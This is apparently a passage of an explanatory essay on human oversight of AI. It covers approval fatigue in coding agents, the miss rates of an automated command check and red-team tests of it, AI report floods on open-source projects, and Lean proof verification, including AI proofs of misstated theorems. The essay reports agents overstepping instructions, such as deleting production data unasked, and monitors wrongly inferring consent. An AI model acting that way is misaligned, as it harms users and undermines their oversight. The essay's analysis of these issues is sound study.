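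Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's catch rate stayed about the same. Fatigue is a likely cause, although the longer sessions may also have involved different people or tasks. Shorter sessions would not have made the testers good reviewers, because they approved about five in six dangerous commands even early on.

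Part of the problem is probably that coding prompts show technical code, which is harder to judge than a plain description such as "buy a $25 lounge pass". In Yan's experiment, participants who decided on every action themselves read plain descriptions that included the recipient or the amount of money, and they blocked 60% of the actions that went beyond the task. Their whole session took about 11 minutes. The comparison with the coding study is loose, because some of the extra actions were harmless favours, such as a call to the airport that 88% of this group approved.

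### Plans and single actions

Claude Code users reject 3% of requests to approve single actions but 39% of plans. In plan mode, the agent studies the project, describes its intended changes, and normally edits nothing until the user approves the plan.

These percentages don't measure how often users catch errors. A user may reject a sound plan because they want a simpler design, and plans may need changes more often than commands do. To compare how well people review plans and commands, researchers would have to plant errors in plans too.

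There are nevertheless good reasons to expect people to do better with plans. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that plans and previews of file changes give users the most information, while most approval prompts show a raw command on one line. Users can also check a plan against what they want, which they know better than any model does. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reasons were that it had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had requested (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky command.

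A user who can spare ten minutes for supervision has six seconds for each of 100 prompts. If the automated check handles the commands, the user can spend those ten minutes on the plan and two or three actions with serious consequences. The check is still necessary because the agent can make mistakes when carrying out a good plan. For example, a user may rightly approve a plan to remove old test data, and the agent may then choose the wrong folder.

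Setting rules in advance also uses attention early, but people may not make full use of it. Another group in Yan's experiment chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which brought the prompts back, and then approved two-thirds of the actions beyond the task that they were asked about. Their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who decided on every action separately. An organisation that wants rules to protect it therefore has to decide some cases in advance, which it can probably do better than a user in the middle of a task.

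Letting software derive the rules from past approvals would be risky. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a preference. A tool that based its rules on the testers' approvals in Anthropic's study would have learned to allow dangerous commands.

### How strong the evidence is

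Anthropic tested its own product and benefits if customers let agents work for longer. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the independent developer Willison (2026) agrees that constant approval prompts don't produce safe behaviour. But he notes that the check still missed 11% of the commands, and wants more independent confirmation of the company's safety claims. Outside firms ran some of the tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the check with simulated attacks, and the check's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it. These attacks were deliberately difficult, so 7% is not the miss rate in ordinary use.

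The testers were not working on their own projects. People may approve deleting test files when they would refuse to delete their own, so 13.6% could be too low for real work. But people may also take more care than usual when they know they are being evaluated.

The 89% may be too high for real work, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous. In March, Anthropic reported a harder test on 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. The check missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that engineers examined, the check recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. The company has since changed the check, so the 17% isn't its current miss rate either.

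The study planted only dangerous commands, so it didn't measure how often the testers or the check would wrongly block harmless ones. In the March test, the check blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions, but harmless actions are far more common than dangerous ones. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then out of 10,000 actions the check would block about nine of the ten dangerous ones and about 40 harmless ones, so about four in five blocks would be mistakes. Most would do little harm, since the agent usually finds another way, but blocking a repair during a system failure could be expensive.

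For the same reason, the number of blocks is a poor measure of safety. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic reports that the payroll software company Gusto found a block in roughly 10% of its sessions, and treats this as evidence that the check is useful. But the figure could equally include many needless blocks.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had explicitly asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user had not requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

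These users were not randomly assigned to a mode. One Gusto engineer Vorwerck interviewed uses auto mode for most work but verifies each action by hand for production systems. If many people do this, manual sessions include more of the work that could cause serious harm.

The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, ten of which involve serious harm, and the systems flag all ten. If they also flag 149 harmless sessions in manual mode and 407 in auto mode, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm is 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, although both modes are equally safe. A randomised trial that counted harm across all sessions would avoid both problems.

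The evidence supports preferring the automated check to habitual clicking, because the gap of 75 percentage points in the controlled study is large enough to allow for considerable error in the measurement. It doesn't show that the check is better than an expert who carefully reviews a few commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, and some customers want to approve anything the agent sends to other people, such as emails. In both cases the user sees few prompts, knows why each one matters and has time to read it, unlike the testers.

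### Code that people have to review

Even if no dangerous command gets through, somebody still has to decide whether the agent's code is good enough to use. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, about half of the developers said they carefully review most or all of the code their agents write. However, 69% agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with the amount that agents write, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible.

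Suppose an agent changes 3,000 lines a day and a careful reviewer reads 300 lines an hour. Reading each day's changes takes ten hours, so the team must slow the agent down, read less carefully or choose what to read. Automated tests can help them choose, but only 38% of the developers said they relied on tests when reviewing an agent's code. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which projects accepted code co-written by AI faster than code written by people alone, with fewer recorded comments and reviews. Reviewers may have scrutinized the AI code less, or the changes may have been simpler.

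Developers who reviewed code carefully also did not reliably approve actions carefully. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who did not (70% against 43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how much they used agents. Knowing about the danger evidently does not ensure careful approval, which fits the mixed results of warnings in experiments. The survey relied on self-reports from volunteers who were not a representative sample.

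### More findings than maintainers can check

Open-source software is free for anyone to use and inspect. Its maintainers, many of them volunteers, decide which changes to accept and which reported flaws to fix. People with AI tools now send them more reports than they can handle. A Linux Foundation survey described in Zorz (2026), *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, found that the problem is worst at large projects, whose maintainers rank burnout as their top concern.

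In early 2026 the curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws because so many were invented. By October its lead developer was describing large numbers of good-quality reports, each of which takes hours or days to assess (Stenberg, 2026, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*). Many are duplicates because different people run the same tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reports that OpenSSL, which provides encryption for much of the internet, used to get about nine security reports and enquiries a month and now gets about 70. If each takes one working day, they occupy more than three people full-time.

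On 1 October, Google stopped accepting submissions to its reward programme for open-source flaws after a rise in invalid reports, according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*.

Better accuracy alone won't clear the backlog of flaw reports. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) describes a programme that reported 1,596 flaws in about nine weeks, all found by an Anthropic model and screened by outside security firms. The firms confirmed 90.8% of the findings they checked, so removing every false report would shrink the backlog by less than a tenth. The programme reported about 25 flaws a day, while maintainers publicly fixed about 1.5. At the time of the count, about 6% of the flaws had a published fix, though maintainers may have fixed others without announcing it.

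One remedy is to make the sender do more of the checking. GitHub now requires people to validate AI-assisted reports about its own products and demonstrate a real effect on security, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). Wolf and Cochran's *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026) describes a pilot with Microsoft in which GitHub reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

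Linus Torvalds, who created the core of the Linux operating system, wants people who use AI to find a flaw to send a fix as well, which would help, but perhaps less than it seems. Stenberg says that the fix is usually quick once a maintainer has confirmed the flaw, and that most of the time goes into understanding the report and deciding whether it is a security problem. If that takes a day and the fix takes an hour, a sender who supplies only the fix saves the maintainer an hour, while clear evidence that the flaw is real and matters could save most of the day.

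## Mathematical proofs checked by software

If an AI writes a mathematical proof in a suitable computer language, software called a proof assistant can check every step, however unreliable the AI is. By comparison, an open-source maintainer may need a day to find out whether an AI's report of a security flaw is right. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, a mathematician imagines receiving a proof from a stranger. If the proof were written on paper, it might take hours of careful reading to tell whether it was brilliant or nonsense, but if it were written for a proof assistant, the mathematician would only need to understand the terms in the theorem's statement.

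Many answers are easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a while, but anyone can quickly confirm that 89 × 97 works. The P versus NP question is whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Computer scientist Lance Fortnow's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that if the answer were yes, a computer could efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long. The question is still open, but AI already finds many such proofs.

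### How a proof assistant works

Leonardo de Moura created Lean, now the most popular proof assistant, at Microsoft in 2013. Users write both the theorem's statement and its proof in Lean's language. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and a few basic assumptions called axioms. MIT lecture notes call everything outside the kernel, including code from language models, "untrusted search". A model can try any step, because the kernel rejects those that don't follow.

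In the review formula, the catch rate for faulty proofs is close to 100%, and the kernel wrongly rejects almost no complete, correct proofs. A less reliable author therefore produces more failed attempts, but the kernel accepts hardly any more false theorems.

Translating a proof into Lean used to take teams of volunteers, but AI can now do it, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. The Xena blog for mathematicians who use Lean reports in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that an ordinary computer ran out of memory while checking this proof. A machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory succeeded.

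### What people still have to check

Lean's reference manual warns that the software can establish that someone has proved a statement, but not that the statement is the one they intended. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove that every prime number above 2 is odd. The table shows four inputs they might give Lean.

| Formal statement | Meaning | Can a proof pass? |
|---|---|---|
| If p is prime and p > 2, then p is odd | The intended theorem | Yes |
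| If p is prime, then p is odd | False, because 2 is prime | No |
| If p is prime and p = 4, then p is odd | Empty, because 4 is not prime | Yes |
| If p is prime, then p is odd, with "2 is odd" added as an axiom | False | Yes |

The second mistake only wastes time, since nobody can prove the statement. Xena gives a similar example with Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so writing "natural numbers" instead of "positive whole numbers" makes the statement false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

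The third mistake, which comes from the lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, is more dangerous. Lean accepts the proof, but the theorem applies to no number at all. The fourth is easier to detect, because Lean can list every axiom a proof uses. Three standard axioms are harmless, but any other needs an explanation, because a single false axiom is enough to prove anything.

An AI that tries to prove many difficult theorems tends to succeed on the misstated ones. Suppose people give it 1,000 formal statements, 20 of which are vacuously true by mistake. If it proves those 20 and a tenth of the other 980, 118 proofs will pass the software's check. About 17% of these are worthless, although only 2% of the statements were wrong. People should therefore check the statement again after a proof succeeds, especially if the proof is surprisingly short.

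How much people have to read to check that a formal statement is right depends on the theorem. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem takes a couple of lines, but the proof takes millions. The AI company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite symmetries. Understanding its statement requires about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them not yet in Lean's expert-checked library. Xena reports not having met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups, and considers the successful proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right. That is reasonable for such a specific theorem, since most wrong definitions would make it false and so impossible to prove. A successful proof is weaker evidence against mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove.

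Lean's manual recommends checking unreviewed AI proofs as strictly as proofs written to deceive. Someone trustworthy should write the theorem statement in a separate file. A program called comparator then checks that the AI proved exactly that statement using only permitted axioms, and several independently written proof-checking kernels recheck the proof. Kernels can have bugs. One that was fixed in July would have let a malicious program pass off a false theorem as proved (Lean, 2026).

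### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved math problems*. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used. The company revised another 14, with changes ranging from proof repairs to an updated citation. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, expects people to find more errors.

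About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did. A sign error that breaks an argument is the kind of mistake Lean's proof-checking kernel catches, even when tired or trusting readers miss it.

A manuscript can come with Lean code that does not check its main result. Xena found that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, or 13%, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. For example, one manuscript presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper.

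Mathematicians who know Lean can check the formal statements against the papers, and anyone with a powerful enough computer can run the code. The roughly 400 manuscripts without code need specialists to read them line by line. On 12 November, Xena reported that nobody had yet systematically carried out the tests on the Lean code, though it had no reason to expect any to fail.

The code and the paper can also contain different proofs. In September, OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow equations, and the company released a paper with a complete Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two do not correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Lean's guarantee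 therefore covers the theorem but not the paper's argument.

A correct proof can also accompany an exaggerated announcement. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists, and described this as part of another famous prize problem. After the release of the Lean code, the physicist and mathematician Peter Woit objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the code proves only a weak form of existence, which the official problem description explicitly excludes. The kernel cannot settle this dispute, because the dispute is about what the prize problem requires.

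### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The 3-SAT problem asks whether any choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that every method of solving it takes at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. Hundreds of papers relied on it to argue that other problems are hard.

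OpenAI's model refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm that runs in time 2 to the power of n·log log n/√(log n), ignoring constants and smaller factors. Because log log n/√(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, the exponent eventually falls below cn for any fixed c > 0. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that the Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound than the paper. The weaker bound still refutes the hypothesis, since any exponent that grows more slowly than n does so.

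The model found the proof on 16 October and OpenAI had checked it in Lean by the next day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. OpenAI announced the result on 26 October, and Anthropic released its own refutation soon after. Within two days of OpenAI's announcement, the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted proofs that aimed for simplicity rather than the best bound. Fortnow recommends starting with O'Donnell's.

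Lean confirms that the theorem is true, but people have to work out what it can be used for. So far the result has little practical use. With logarithms to base 2, the fraction is still about 0.97 for a million variables and 0.66 for 2^100 variables. Fortnow expects that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the programs that people already use for such problems.

### Understanding as the goal

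On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, objected to AI companies' race to solve famous problems. According to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026), they called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the goal of "conceptual understanding and insight". A solution to a famous problem used to be a sign that someone had found new ideas, which others then studied and simplified. If a machine produces solutions faster than people can absorb them, the number of solved problems no longer measures how much mathematicians have learned. On this view, checking a proof in Lean can confirm that a problem has been solved, but not that mathematicians understand it better.

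People can also check a proof without understanding it. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a student in 1985 confirming every step of a difficult proof. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he had none. He understood the result only years later, after he and a colleague had written a different proof.

Once a proof is known to be correct, human readers can look for the idea that makes it work, find a shorter proof and see what else follows. Bernardo Subercaseaux, for instance, noticed that the refutation also gives a faster way for ordinary computers to simulate hypothetical machines that can guess. Russell Impagliazzo, who co-proposed the refuted hypothesis and is helping to organise an independent review of the proofs, said in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that the thinking behind a solution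 is often more valuable than the solution.

The refutation suggests that people can quickly come to understand a machine's proof. But it was one of the most famous results of the year, and few of the 722 manuscripts will attract such expert readers. AI may also take over the work of explaining proofs. Impagliazzo expects AI to do most of the solving and people to do the verifying and explaining "until next year". Within hours of the release of the Yang–Mills code, other groups were using AI agents to write readable explanations of it.

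The force of the medallists' objection depends on what someone wants from a proof. An engineer who needs to know whether a formula always holds can rely on a verified theorem that nobody understands. A true statement without an explanation is much less useful to a mathematician who is training students or choosing which problem to work on next.

### Why most decisions about people lack such a check

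A proof shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but in most decisions about people, the assumptions themselves are in doubt. In Allegheny County, faulty database queries made families' records look emptier than they were, so the risk model could follow its formula correctly and still produce a wrong score. A proof that the software applied the formula correctly would not have revealed the fault.

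For many decisions, no one can write a formal statement of what makes them right. Whether a court should release a defendant, for example, depends on what that person will do and on how the court weighs a needless detention against a new offence. Software could prove that release follows from a 10% risk of a new offence and a 50% threshold for detention, but it could not prove that either number is correct.

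Reliable checks can still exist for parts of a decision. For example, a person can look up a lawyer's citations, and automated checks can stop an AI agent from breaking a fixed rule. The table gives other examples.

| Output | What software can confirm | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit payment | The amount follows from the recorded income and the rules | Whether the record is right and complete |
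| Hospital rota | Every shift has enough staff and nobody exceeds the legal hours | Whether the rota is fair |
| Computer program | The code meets a formal specification | Whether the specification describes what users need |

The last row is the closest to mathematics. For example, the main requirement for a file compression program is simply that decompressing a compressed file must return the original, whereas no sentence that simple defines a good hiring decision.

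For some problems, a solution is easy to check, but a claim that no solution exists is hard to check. A manager can quickly confirm that a proposed rota obeys the rules, but if software reports that no valid rota exists, trying a few won't confirm it. Some solvers therefore produce a certificate, a record of their reasoning that a small independent program can check. An organisation can ask for something similar from an AI that handles benefit claims. With each "not eligible" decision, the system would have to return the rule that excludes the claimant and the record that triggers it. Software could check that the rule applies to that record, and the claimant could dispute the record.

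Partial checks also change how much human review is worth doing. In the earlier example, 5% of outputs were wrong, and reviewing every output was worthwhile only while the error rate was above about 2.8%. If software first removes three-fifths of the errors, the rate falls to 2% and full review is no longer worthwhile. The remaining errors are mostly wrong facts and poor judgements, so reviewers would do better to spend their time checking doubtful or disputed cases against the original documents.
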